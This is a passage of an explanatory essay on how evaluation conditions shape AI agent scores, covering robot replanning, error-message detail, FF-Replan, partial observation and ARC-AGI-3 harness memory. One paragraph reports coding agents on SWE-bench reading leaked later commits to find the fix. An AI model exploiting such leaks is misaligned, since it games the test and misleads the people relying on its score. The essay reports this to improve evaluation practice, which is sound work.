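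The papers on the elaborate agents had not compared them with plain retries, so it was unclear whether reflection and debugging had helped or the agents had just benefited from several attempts and a way to check them. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether such methods help on harder problems, such as those in SWE-bench. The models are old now, but the same problem can affect comparisons of newer ones. An agent with example tests and five attempts works under different conditions from an agent with one attempt and no tests, even if both results are reported as HumanEval scores.

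### Replanning in matched robot experiments

To measure the effect of replanning alone, an experimenter has to switch it on and off while keeping the rest of the system the same. *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulated robot arm. A vision-language model, GPT-5.5, controls the arm by writing a short Python function that turns sensor readings into movements. In the closed-loop version, the function runs for 50 time steps, then the model uses new camera images and the record of what happened to rewrite it. An episode lasts 500 steps, so the model can write code about ten times. In the single-query version, the model writes one function at the start, which runs until the episode ends.

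Both versions attempted the same 57 tasks once each. The closed-loop version completed 20 (35.1%, 95% confidence interval 24.0% to 48.1%), and the single-query version completed two (3.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.0% to 11.9%). The tasks came from three families. These intervals and the ones for each family below use Wilson's formula, which suits small samples.

| Task family | Tasks | Replanning every 50 steps | Single query |
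|---|---|---|---|
| Object Picks | 10 | 60.0% (31–83%) | 10.0% (2–40%) |
| Kitchen Scenes | 30 | 33.3% (19–51%) | 3.3% (1–17%) |
| Living-Room Scenes | 17 | 23.5% (10–47%) | 0.0% (0–18%) |
| All | 57 | 35.1% (24–48%) | 3.5% (1–12%) |

On these figures, the intervals overlap in every family except the kitchen tasks, although Naouali and colleagues write that they do not overlap in any. Overlap does not prove that there was no difference, and the pooled result is clear, but the claim that replanning helped in each family is based on very few episodes.

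The single-query robot's function received fresh readings at every step, including the exact positions of objects, and could react to them. The experiment switched off the use of a model to observe the scene again and change the function. In terms of the five meanings, both robots had the output of each step, but only one could revise its plan.

The closed-loop version also made about ten model calls for every one made by the single-query version, and the experiment had no control that used as many calls in another way, such as drafting and checking one long program. The prompt may also have favoured replanning, because each of its worked examples covers a single phase of a task, such as closing the gripper on a milk carton. Such examples are less help to a model that has to write the program for the whole task at once. The tenfold ratio is therefore best read as a result about this system,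 not as a measure of the general value of replanning.

Replanning helped the robot recover from some failed grasps. In the logs of 75 pick-and-place episodes, including some from outside the main comparison, 55 episodes had at least one failed grasp, where the gripper closed but the object stayed on the surface. In 15 of the 55 (27.3%), the model later rewrote the code and the robot lifted the object, typically three rewrites after the miss. In the other 40, the robot did not lift the object before time ran out. Naouali and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that the single-query robot's recovery rate was zero "by construction". That goes too far, since a function that reads an object's height could include an instruction to try again if the object has not moved.

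Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025) report a larger test on simpler tasks in *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications*. Their simulated robot rearranged objects on a table, for instance by putting fruit on a plate and everything else in a basket, while obeying rules about the order of moves. The language model chose the objects and their destinations, and conventional software moved the arm. Nothing on the table moved unless the robot moved it. They tested three models in each of four environments, making 12 scenarios, and ran 50 trials per scenario, each from a different starting arrangement.

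The open-loop planner made one plan. The closed-loop planner started with the same plan but could replan once if an action failed. The closed-loop planner put all the objects in their places more often in all 12 scenarios, by 21.7% on average, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. Replanning helped because the models' initial plans contained errors, such as placing one object where it would collide with another. The world was static, so there were no outside changes to track.

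Replanning did not help the robot obey the rules about order. The closed-loop planner did better on that measure in one scenario and worse in three, and none of the differences was significant. Wang and colleagues attribute this largely to the planner having only one chance to replan. Error detection probably matters too. The arm's software rejects a placement that would cause a collision, and the rejection triggers a new plan. But if the robot moves the apple before the lemon when the rules require the opposite, the action succeeds because it is physically easy, and nothing triggers a new plan. In several scenarios, replanning therefore led the robot to place many more objects correctly but complete hardly any more tasks, because completing a task also required following the rules.

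More frequent replanning was not clearly better either. Planners that replanned after every two actions had the highest completion rate in 10 of the 12 scenarios, but only two of those results were significant. Replanning can correct a mistake, but it can also spoil a plan that was right. Showing the model its previous plan, with a note of which actions had succeeded and which had failed, made more difference, raising completion rates in 21 of 24 comparisons, 13 of them significantly. Without this information, some planners failed almost completely. The models were small or mid-sized and from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to stronger planners.

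### How much an error message gives away

Two agents may both be allowed to replan and still learn very different amounts from a failure. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) allows a direct comparison of such agents. Its 108 household tasks in a simulated home test whether agents revise their plans when the scene is not as they expected. An agent told to make coffee, drink it and wash the mug may find that the mug is already dirty, and then that the sink is full of other things. At each turn the agent writes a complete plan, but the simulator carries out only the first step. The agent then sees a new image and must plan again. The simulator handles walking and grasping, so a failure is more likely to come from the plan than from clumsy movement.

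In the standard version, the agent learns whether each action succeeded or failed, but not why. Tupini and colleagues also tested a version with no such signal and one with detailed explanations. Suppose the agent tries to clean a mug that is on the counter. Without a signal, it has to notice from the image that the mug is still dirty. In the standard version, it learns that the action failed. In the detailed version, it learns that the mug must be in the sink, which is nearly an instruction for the next step.

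Removing the success signal lowered scores, and detailed messages raised them for every model. With detailed messages but no images, three models (Qwen3-VL, Mistral-Large-3 and Maverick) could match or beat their scores from the standard version with images. The strongest vision models still did much better with images. In announcing Microsoft's *AsgardBench*, the researchers caution that detailed failure messages can hide a model's poor interpretation of images, because the model can rely on the explanations instead. A high score with such messages is good evidence that the agent will do well where failures are explained, but poor evidence that it will do well where it must see for itself that a mug is dirty.

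For coding agents, helpful messages often come from a language server, a program that runs alongside a code editor, analyses code as someone writes it, and reports problems such as text passed to a function that expects a number. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes agents that receive these warnings while they are still writing and correct their mistakes before finishing their turn. The user never sees the errors and the build never fails, so the agent appears to have got the code right on its first attempt.

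A developer's own computer usually has a language server, but a container built for an evaluation may not. Without one, a mistake the server would have flagged goes unnoticed until the agent builds the program. The agent then has to spend extra turns finding it, and may already have written several other files that depend on the faulty one. Conversely, the test may have a well-configured server when the user's computer does not. Two machines with servers can also differ, because newer versions give more precise warnings and the project's settings determine which problems are flagged. Microsoft reports these effects from experience and does not publish figures for their size.

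The language server makes it less clear what counts as a "first attempt", because the agent may have made and corrected five mistakes within what the harness counts as a single turn. Pass@1 is still a fair measure of such an agent, but only for users who have the same tools, since they get a working program from a single run.

### FF-Replan and problems with dead ends

The robot experiments don't show how far an agent can get by replanning alone, without considering risks beforehand. Researchers in automated planning got a surprising answer in 2004 from the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition, which tested programs on problems where actions had random effects. A server sent each program the starting state and the goal, then sent back the resulting state after each action. Programs had 15 minutes per problem to complete up to 30 trials. Most entrants used methods that calculate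 with the probabilities of the random effects.

The winner ignored them. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe how their program worked:

1. Replace every random action with a deterministic one that always has its most likely effect.
2. Find a plan for this simplified problem with FF, a fast planner for deterministic problems.
3. Carry out the plan until the real state differs from the expected one.
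4. Make a new plan from the state in which the program now finds itself, and continue.

A later version turned each possible effect of an action into a separate action, so the planner could in effect choose which outcome it would get. That version did not officially enter the 2006 competition, but on the same problems it had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of the nine categories.

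The approach worked because most surprises in these problems were harmless. In *Blocksworld*, a program builds a tower from blocks and sometimes drops one. A dropped block adds time, but the program can pick it up again, so even a plan made without considering drops produces a tower with enough attempts.

Two other problems from 2004 show how replanning can fail when some setbacks are irreversible. In both, a car has to reach a destination and may get a flat tyre on the way. In the first, the driver can call a breakdown service for a spare, at a cost, and FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 trials. In the second, there is no breakdown service, and spares are available only along one of two routes. A flat tyre without a spare is then a dead end, a state from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal. FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of 30 trials, while another entrant that took the risk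 into account succeeded in all 30. FF-Replan received the same feedback and could replan as freely in both problems. The main difference was whether it could recover from a flat tyre.

Yoon and colleagues wrote that their results looked impressive largely because most competition problems did not test the full difficulty of planning under chance. They suggested that future organisers use a replanner to check that their problems were hard enough.

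In *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, Little and Thiebaux (2007) set out to define the problems that defeat replanning, which they called "probabilistically interesting". The essay *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) explains their conditions in plain terms: there must be more than one path to the goal, the agent's choices must affect which path it takes, and there must be a dead end that the agent can avoid without giving up on the goal. Calculating the odds brings no advantage when every path is equally likely to end badly, and replanning will eventually reach the goal when no path can end badly.

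In one example, a person is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Climbing down without it takes one action and has a 40% chance of a fatal fall. Calling for help and then climbing down the ladder always works, but takes two actions. FF-Replan simplifies the problem by keeping only the most likely effect of each action, so climbing down without the ladder appears to be safe. The planner picks this plan because it is shorter, and succeeds only 60% of the time. Replanning cannot make up the difference, because the only unexpected outcome that could trigger a new plan is the fatal fall.

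(The documentation of this problem is a small warning in itself. In the version that Thiébaux and Little wrote for the 2008 competition, the introductory story gives the climber a 50-50 chance, but the code sets the probability of death at 0.4. A planner's score depends on the code.)

The problem comes from discarding the probabilities, not from replanning itself. Suppose the simplified problem gives each effect with probability p a cost of −ln p, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest total cost. Climbing down safely then costs −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and calling for help costs −ln 1, which is 0, so the planner calls for help. This fixes the roof problem but not every other one. *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* (2017) reports that a replanner with a carefully chosen simplification can quickly find successful plans even in problems known for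 their dead ends, though with few guarantees about the quality of those plans.

Ignoring chance can also waste effort where there are no dead ends. *POrTAL* (2025), which presents a planner partly inspired by FF-Replan, describes a robot looking for a cup that is probably on the desk but may be on the kitchen table. The sensible route passes the table on the way to the desk. FF-Replan would generally go to the desk first and walk back if the cup was not there. This detour just makes the robot slower if the test has no step limit, but it can make the robot fail if the limit is strict.

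The flight rebooking task can also reach a dead end. Suppose one agent cancels the old ticket before trying to buy the new one, while another buys the new ticket first. On the frozen database, both agents get the passenger onto the later flight and receive the same score. On the live system, another customer may take the last seat on that flight before the agent can buy it. If the agent tried to buy first, the passenger still has the original booking. If it cancelled first, it gets a clear error message and can replan, but the old seat may already be gone.

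### Differences among agents that all receive feedback

An evaluation report should state whether the model sees the results of its actions and can change course, because some benchmarks don't allow this even though nearly every agent product of 2026 does. In TaskBench, as Li and colleagues describe it, the model turns a request into a complete plan of tool calls before any tool runs. In Mind2Web, the agent sees saved snapshots of websites, and the grader compares each action it proposes with the action a human took. The agent's own actions never take effect, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes. Either kind of test can be useful, but a high score on one is no evidence that the agent can recover from errors.

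Labeling an interactive benchmark "closed-loop" would add little. A more precise description of the feedback would be more useful, because interactive tests still differ in how well the agent can detect errors, how many attempts it gets and what it can undo.

Error detection varied within single experiments. The tabletop robot detected collisions but not violations of the ordering rules, and the household agents did better when the simulator explained their mistakes. In an office, many errors produce no error message. A spreadsheet will accept last year's sales figures in this year's column, and an agent that learns of problems only through such messages will continue without correcting the mistake.

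Limits on attempts are just as easy to miss. Tupini and colleagues stop a run after ten impossible actions in a row, or once the agent has repeated an action or sequence more than eight times. They also cap total steps at twice the length of a known solution, with a minimum of 20, and stop an agent sooner if it seems to be stuck. They chose these numbers after observing how agents behaved, and acknowledge that an agent might have succeeded with more steps. Users may tolerate more or fewer attempts than these limits allow. Someone who watches a robot fail to pick up the same mug five times will probably step in, but an agent tidying files overnight could try a hundred times without bothering anyone.

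Whether a mistake is reversible depends on the environment, even when the agent and its feedback stay the same. A coding agent in a container can usually undo a bad edit in a few turns, and if it wrecks the container, the evaluator can start a new one. The same agent with access to a company's live database could permanently delete records that have no backup.

These differences can also combine. When the airline's payment system times out, the agent has detected a possible failure and may have plenty of attempts left, but it should retry only if the first charge did not go through. Whether it can check the payment depends on how much of the reservation system it can see.

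## Full and partial observation

After the payment timeout, the airline's records contain either one charge or none. The observation function, O(o | s, a), gives the probability of seeing o in state s after action a, and so determines whether the agent can tell these two states apart. If the agent can open the payment record, it can check for a charge. Otherwise, it sees the same timeout message in both states and cannot distinguish them by reasoning about the message.

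Under Li and colleagues' strict definition, full observation means that the observation is identical to the state. The agent can then choose each action from its current observation alone, because its history adds no useful information. Under partial observation, the agent sees an incomplete or noisy version of the state and has to use its history to infer what it can't see. One of their fully observed examples is GVGAI-LLM, which gives the model a text description of a game's rules and current status at every step. WebArena is partially observed, because its agents use working websites but see only the open tab or the part of a page that fits in the window.

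For an evaluation, it makes more sense to apply this definition only to the parts of the state that matter to the task. Applied to the whole state, it would exclude nearly all real software, since no agent sees the full contents of a server's memory. An agent that sees every relevant seat, fare and rule has full observation for a rebooking, even if it cannot see the crew roster. If its task were to find a replacement pilot, the same screen would give it only partial observation.

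Observation and determinism are independent of each other. Backgammon players see the whole board but cannot predict the dice. In *Battleship*, players fire at ships they cannot see on a grid, but the ships do not move, so a shot at a given square always has the same result.

### One hidden fare rule and one query

An agent that cannot see the state can keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state the environment might be in. The standard model of such an agent is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, give its rule for updating a belief b after action a and observation o:

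b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the probability of each new state s′ after the action, before the agent observes o. Multiplying by the observation function then gives more weight to the states that make o likely. Dividing by P(o | b, a), the overall probability of seeing o, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the passenger's ticket falls under one of two fare rules, and the reservation does not show which. Under rule A, the agent must change the existing ticket, and under rule B, it must cancel the ticket and buy a new one. Following the wrong procedure forfeits the ticket, so the agent cannot then try the other. In the past, 70% of such tickets have fallen under rule A. An agent that cannot learn anything more should always follow rule A, and it will succeed 70% of the time.

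Now allow the agent one query to a fare tool that names the right rule 90% of the time and the wrong rule otherwise. The query does not change the reservation, so the sum in the formula just returns the old belief. If the tool answers "A", the agent's belief in rule A becomes

0.9 × 0.7 / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.63 / 0.66, or about 95%.

If the tool answers "B", the agent's belief in rule B becomes 0.27 / 0.34, or about 79%. Either way, the agent does best by following the tool's answer, which raises its success rate from 70% to 90%. A perfectly accurate tool would raise it to 100%.

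A query helps only if some answer would change what the agent does. If the tool were right only 60% of the time, an answer of "B" would raise the agent's belief in rule B from 30% to about 39%. Rule A would remain more likely, so the agent would follow it whatever the tool answered and still succeed 70% of the time.

Language models do not usually write out such calculations. Fang and Ke argue that a model's reasoning can approximate them if its history contains informative observations and its assumptions about how the environment works are right. The agent's belief is then spread across remarks in its notes and reasoning, such as "this fare is probably changeable, but I should check".

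### Information that is hidden, noisy, available on request or lost

Some information stays hidden whatever the agent does. For example, it has no tool for finding out that another customer is about to buy the last seat. It can only choose a plan that does little harm if it guesses wrong, such as buying the new ticket before cancelling the old one.

Noisy information reaches the agent but may be wrong. In *MM-tau-p²* (2026), a benchmark of customer service by voice, the agent works from a transcript of the user's speech made by speech-recognition software. The software could transcribe a flight time of "five fifteen" as "five fifty". The benchmark logs the transcript, so an evaluator can check whether a mistake came from the agent's reasoning or from the transcript.

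Repeating a noisy query helps if the errors are independent. In the fare example, two independent answers of "A" would raise the belief in rule A to 99.5%. But if the tool is wrong because it reads an outdated copy of the rules, it will give the same wrong answer each time, so the second query adds no information.

Other information is available if the agent looks it up. Strictly speaking, even the frozen airline database is partially observed, because the agent starts with only the passenger's request and has to look up the rest. With reliable tools and ten calls, this is a mild limitation. It becomes more serious as the number of places to look grows, as apparently happened in WorkWorlds, where agents had to search a whole company's records.

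An agent may also lose information it has already seen. It might read a fare rule at its third call, but by the fortieth the harness may have dropped that message to save space. The environment showed the agent the rule, so the loss comes from the harness, which is part of the agent. If the record is still available, the agent can reopen it, but only if something in its context indicates that the rule exists.

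### Planning with and without observation

Partial observation changes what counts as a plan. In classical planning, the planner knows the starting state and the single effect of every action, so a plan can be a fixed sequence of actions.

In conformant planning, the planner knows only that the starting state is one of several, and it observes nothing while the plan runs. Actions may also have more than one possible effect. The planner needs a single sequence of actions that reaches the goal in every case. For example, a robot that does not know its position in a ten-metre corridor can drive left for ten metres. It ends up at the left-hand wall wherever it started, assuming the wall stops it.

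Contingent planning adds some observation, so the plan can branch on what the agent sees. If the fare tool is always right, "query the tool, then follow the rule it returns" is a contingent plan that always works. The fare problem has no conformant plan, because either procedure could forfeit the ticket. It would have one if the system rejected the wrong procedure and left the ticket untouched, because the agent could then attempt both without reading the replies. An agent that replans doesn't have to write out every branch in advance, but it still has to query the tool before doing anything irreversible.

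Theorists classify these problems by how hard it is to decide whether a guaranteed plan exists, when the problem is written compactly as yes-or-no facts and rules for actions:

| Planning problem | Observation while the plan runs | Form of the plan | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | None needed | One sequence | PSPACE-complete |
| Conformant | None | One sequence that works in every case | EXPSPACE-complete |
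| Contingent | Some | A plan with branches | 2-EXPTIME-complete |

Tom Bylander published the classical result in 1994, Patrik Haslum and Peter Jonsson the conformant one in 1999, and Jussi Rintanen the contingent one in 2004. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the problem's description. EXPSPACE allows exponential memory, and 2-EXPTIME allows time that grows as an exponential of an exponential. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

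The jump comes from the number of possible beliefs. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 states. A planner that cannot see the state must track the set of states it might be in, and there are 2^1024 such sets, a number with 309 digits.

These results show that no method can efficiently solve every large problem of these kinds, but they show very little about a particular benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed list of tasks, usually ones that people can solve, and it may contain none of the hard cases. The results also concern plans that are certain to work, whereas an evaluation measures how often an agent succeeds. A label such as "partially observable" is not enough to rank two benchmarks by difficulty. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing crates around a warehouse, is PSPACE-complete even though it is fully observed, while an agent can learn the hidden fare rule with one query.

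### Agents that do not check their assumptions

Fang and Ke examined whether language-model agents look for missing information when their assumptions about an environment are wrong. In one task, an agent moves a simulated robot arm to a target while avoiding obstacles. The arm goes where the agent sends it in the basic version, but in the perturbed version the controller adds the same offset to every command, so an arm sent to (3, 2) might end up at (4, 2).

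Although this is called "noisy dynamics", the perturbed arm is still deterministic, because the offset never changes. The agent does not know the offset at first, but a single test movement can reveal it, and the agent can then subtract it from every later command. If the offset changed at random with each movement, the agent could never fully correct for it.

Fang and Ke's method, InfoSeeker, prompts the model to plan diagnostic actions of this kind, summarise what it learned, and only then plan the task. They compared it with four other planning methods that could also respond to feedback, and allowed 100 steps per task. With Gemini Flash 2.0, InfoSeeker moved the perturbed arm to its target in 80% of cases. The best of the other methods succeeded in 6%, although it had succeeded every time with the basic arm. Seeing that the arm had missed its target was evidently not enough for the agents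 to work out why.

The paper's headline gain of 74 percentage points comes from this one comparison. With GPT-4o on the same task, InfoSeeker scored 22% and the best alternative scored 12%. InfoSeeker came first in ten of the 12 such comparisons across both models and all the perturbed tasks, and its average lead over the best alternative in all 12 was about 19 points. That average includes a 24-point loss in a task where the agent had to rearrange several stacks of blocks without knowing at first what was in its inventory. In that task, GPT-4o with one of the older methods scored 50%, slightly more than its 48% when it knew the inventory from the start.

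The experiment supports only the conclusion that agents based on these two models, both now old, often failed to test their assumptions unless the prompt told them to. An evaluation in which every tool behaves as described would not reveal this weakness.

### Screenshots, phones and commit histories

It is often unclear how much an agent observes. An agent on the airline's website may receive a screenshot or the page's underlying structure, which lists its text, links and buttons. A screenshot usually leaves out anything below the edge of the window or inside a closed menu, so an agent that sees only the screenshot may not know there are fare rules if they sit in a collapsed panel. The structure may include this hidden content but lack whatever the page draws as a picture. An agent that reads only the structure may therefore not find any free seats if the seat map is an image. An evaluator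 has to decide from the task which format gives fuller observation.

In customer support, part of the state may be accessible only to the customer. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents under this condition in a telecom setting. The agent can read and change the phone company's records, but only the simulated user can check or operate the phone, using 30 tools for actions such as turning off airplane mode. If mobile data has stopped working, the agent has to ask the user what the status bar shows and explain what to press. The grader then checks the state of the phone.

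Barres and colleagues model this as a decentralised POMDP, in which two parties act on a shared world and each observes only part of it. They also tested a "no-user" mode, where the agent operates the phone's tools itself. The success rate of single runs was around 20 percentage points lower in the normal mode, where GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. These models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the drop may be quite different for current agents.

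The 20-point drop can't be attributed to partial observation alone, because no-user mode changes more than what the agent can see. The agent can also operate the phone, and it no longer has to explain anything to a person who may misunderstand. Errors by the simulated user can also cause failures. Barres and colleagues found errors in 16% of its telecom conversations and critical errors in 6%. Even if every critical error spoiled a run that would otherwise have succeeded, that would account for less than a third of the drop. A third mode, in which the agent sees the phone's status but the user still presses the buttons, would separate the effect of observation from that of control.

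An agent can also observe more than the designer intended. Each SWE-bench task starts from a copy of a software project as it was just before somebody fixed a bug. In September 2025, a report on the benchmark's GitHub page pointed out that some copies still contained later commits (saved changes to the project). An agent that listed the whole commit history could find the fix, or a message describing it, and the report gave examples of agents doing so. The benchmark's set-up code now removes the later commits.

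The software determines the agent's actual observation function, even when it differs from the benchmark's description. According to the description, the agent worked from the old code and the bug report, but the container also held the solution in the project's history. A programmer fixing a new bug cannot look up the solution this way, so any run that used the history overstated how well the agent would do at work. The examples do not show how much this raised any published score. An agent may also list a project's history for ordinary reasons, such as to see why somebody wrote a line a certain way, so the command alone does not prove that it was looking for the solution.

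### Memory and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation. The agent receives no instructions and must work out each game's rules and goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with a human baseline, so it is not a plain success rate. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported headline scores for the same model on the same games of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

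The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and each model carries forward whatever notes it keeps. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for managing context. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

It is clearer to treat memory as separate from observation. The observation function describes what the environment sends to the agent, and ARC Prize states that the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game. The harness then determines how much of the history h the model still has when it chooses an action. If m(h) is the part the harness keeps, the model's policy is π(a | m(h)). The two harnesses can have the same observation function but a different m. On this reading,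 the two scores belong to two different agents built on the same model.

Memory matters a great deal in these games because the rules are hidden, and a player has to infer over many moves what a switch does. If the harness discards that reasoning, the model has to repeat it or find the conclusion in its notes. Astra's notes were terse and precise. One recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west.

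Even so, the gap between the two headline scores is not a measure of what memory is worth. They come from different reasoning efforts, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize published the scores for every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
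| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

At equal reasoning effort, the gap between the two harnesses ranges from about 36 points to about 80. Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the other, perhaps because a model that keeps its conclusions needs less reasoning to reach them again. Each score comes from a single run, according to ARC Prize's testing policy, so small differences within the other harness, such as 98.4% against 98.6%, mean little, but the gap between the harnesses is far too consistent to be due to chance.

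The harnesses also differ in more than one respect, a problem that an earlier experiment illustrates. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

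Only the dropped messages contained observations. The discarded reasoning was the model's own work, which it could in principle have redone from the record of its moves. OpenAI changed both settings together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. OpenAI also says it trains its models with their reasoning retained, so some of the loss may come from putting the model in a situation it was not trained for. Running all four combinations of the two settings would show how much each matters. A further comparison, with the full history of observations but no private reasoning, would come closer to isolating the effect of lost observations.

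Some evidence also suggests that reading the games was not the main obstacle, at least for an earlier model. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, in a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness was made for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The model could evidently work with the format in which it received the game's state. But a harness written for one game may do some of the interpreting for the model, which weakens this evidence.

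ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which kind of harness gives the more useful score. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize, in its reply to OpenAI's July results, defended a standardised approach without provider-specific settings as the fair way to compare models. OpenAI prefers the settings its customers use. Someone choosing between two companies' models needs scores from a common harness, but a score with memory intact is more useful to someone who has already chosen Astra, because they will probably run it that way. Even a common interface can treat models unequally, and part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features available for Claude.

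ARC Prize now publishes both scores with the harness labelled, but news reports can easily omit the label. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement was still very large, but readers who saw only the first comparison would have credited the new model with the effect of a different harness.

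### Checking that more information improves the score

An evaluator can test how well an agent copes with partial observation by showing it more of the state and checking whether it does better. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) build their guidelines around this comparison in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*. The guidelines are for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error in the environment, but much of the reasoning also applies to language-model agents.

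Their first recommendation is to cover several forms of partial observation, because an agent may handle one and fail at another. A popular test hides the speed of a simulated robot's joints. That is often a mild handicap, since the agent can estimate speed from a few successive positions. Doing well there is poor evidence that it could remember which rooms of a building it has already searched. Tao and colleagues describe eight common categories and do not claim that the list is complete:

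- noise added to measurements;
- objects hidden behind others or too far away to see;
- objects whose condition the agent must test and remember;
- uncertainty about the agent's own location;
- missing positions or speeds;
- opponents whose strategy is unknown;
- environments that change from one episode to the next;
- long random sequences that the agent must memorise.

Their benchmark, POBAX, excludes the last of these because it tests only memory length. It also excludes unknown opponents, which are left to multi-agent benchmarks.

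Tao and colleagues also recommend checking that an environment is "memory improvable", meaning that agents do better with more information about the state when other factors are roughly equal. They illustrate this with three versions of *Battleship*. In the hardest, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit, so it has to remember where it has fired. In the next, it sees a grid of all its hits and misses. In the easiest, it also sees the ships. An agent with a good memory should be able to do as well in the hardest version as in the middle one, but it will usually do worse than in the easiest, because remembering old shots does not reveal where the ships are.

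If scores differ widely between these versions, an agent that improves on the hardest one has probably become better at remembering. If the scores are similar, either the missing information hardly matters or something else is limiting the agents' scores, and a better score is little evidence of how well the agent handles partial observation.

The check sometimes fails in established benchmarks. In the robot tests with hidden positions or speeds, Tao and colleagues compared agents that saw the full state but had no memory with agents that saw only part of it but had a recurrent neural network, which carries information from step to step. The agents with the full state did worse more often than not, despite having more information. Because the agents also differed in their type of network, Tao and colleagues conclude that the choice of network strongly affects the scores. They also found that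 results changed with the width of the network and with how many copies of the environment the agent trained in at once, even though the total amount of experience stayed the same.

The same check is easier to run on a language-model agent, because the evaluator can show the agent more information without retraining anything. In the telecom tasks, for instance, the harness could append the phone's current status to each of the user's messages. Other factors would still not be exactly equal, because the added text takes up context and may distract the model. A perfect reasoner would ignore whatever it did not need, but an actual agent could see more of the state and solve fewer tasks.

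## The argument that unstated conditions leave only an upper bound

The airline has a success rate from the frozen test and wants to know what to expect on the live system. According to one argument, a success rate published without its conditions is at best an upper bound on reliability in use. The agent may do worse than the figure, by an unknown amount, but it will not do better. The argument has four premises:

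1. A success rate belongs to the agent and the conditions together.
2. Benchmark conditions are usually easier than the conditions of use.
3. Harder conditions do not raise the success rate.
4. A reader who does not know the test conditions cannot estimate how much the rate will change.

If the agent and the tasks stay the same, the first three premises give

S(agent, task set, conditions of use) ≤ S(agent, task set, test conditions)

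and the last one adds that the reader cannot tell how far apart the two sides are.

An upper bound can justify rejecting an agent but not approving one. If the airline needs a 95% success rate and the frozen test gives 54%, it can reject the agent without a live trial. If the test gives 99%, the live rate could still be anywhere from 0% to 99%.

A published score is an upper bound only if the benchmark's conditions are easier than the conditions of use and harder conditions do not raise the success rate. If either assumption is false, the agent may beat its score in use, and the score is just a result from a different setting.

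"Easier" also needs a definition that does not mention the score. If it means "produces a higher success rate", then harder conditions cannot raise success by definition, and anyone who claims that benchmarks are easier is assuming what the reader wanted to find out. It is better to call one setting easier than another if it involves less harmful chance, gives more feedback or shows more of the state, with everything else equal. Some pairs of settings then cannot be ranked. A frozen airline test in which the agent must write all ten calls in advance involves less chance than the live system but also gives less feedback, so the argument gives no bound in either direction.

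The least disputed part of the argument is that a score depends on the test conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, holds that if a capability claim omits how the testers drew out the model's abilities, it is only a claim about a testing configuration.

The claim that benchmarks are easier is more doubtful. *DuMateBench* (2026) observes that agents in real use rarely work under ideal conditions, and tests them with missing information and unstable tools. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) agrees that benchmarks leave out much of the mess of real tasks, but also describes benchmark runs that fail because of a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a fragile button. At work, a person might clear the CAPTCHA in a few seconds.

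Companies can also deliberately make the conditions of use easier. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which surveyed and interviewed people who build deployed agents, found teams that give their agents read-only access, hide the details of production systems behind simpler interfaces, or check changes in a sandbox before they take effect. An airline could do the same by giving its agent one "move passenger" tool in place of the ten separate calls.

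The premises are also in tension. A reader who knows nothing about the test conditions cannot know that they were easier than the conditions of use. The reader can rely only on a general tendency for tests to be easier, if there is one. That makes the inequality a reasonable guess about most benchmarks, but it doesn't establish the inequality for a particular benchmark.

### Extra information and the ideal agent

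The claim that harder conditions do not raise success can be proved in one case, where an ideal agent, which always follows the best available policy, gets less feedback or sees less of the state. Suppose an evaluator runs two versions of a test with the same tasks, transition function and grader. At each step, the agent sees x in the poorer version and both x and y in the richer one.

1. Take any policy for the poorer version. It chooses each action from the history of x.
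2. Follow the same policy in the richer version, ignoring every y. The agent takes the same actions with the same probabilities, so the environment passes through the same states with the same probabilities and the success rate stays the same.
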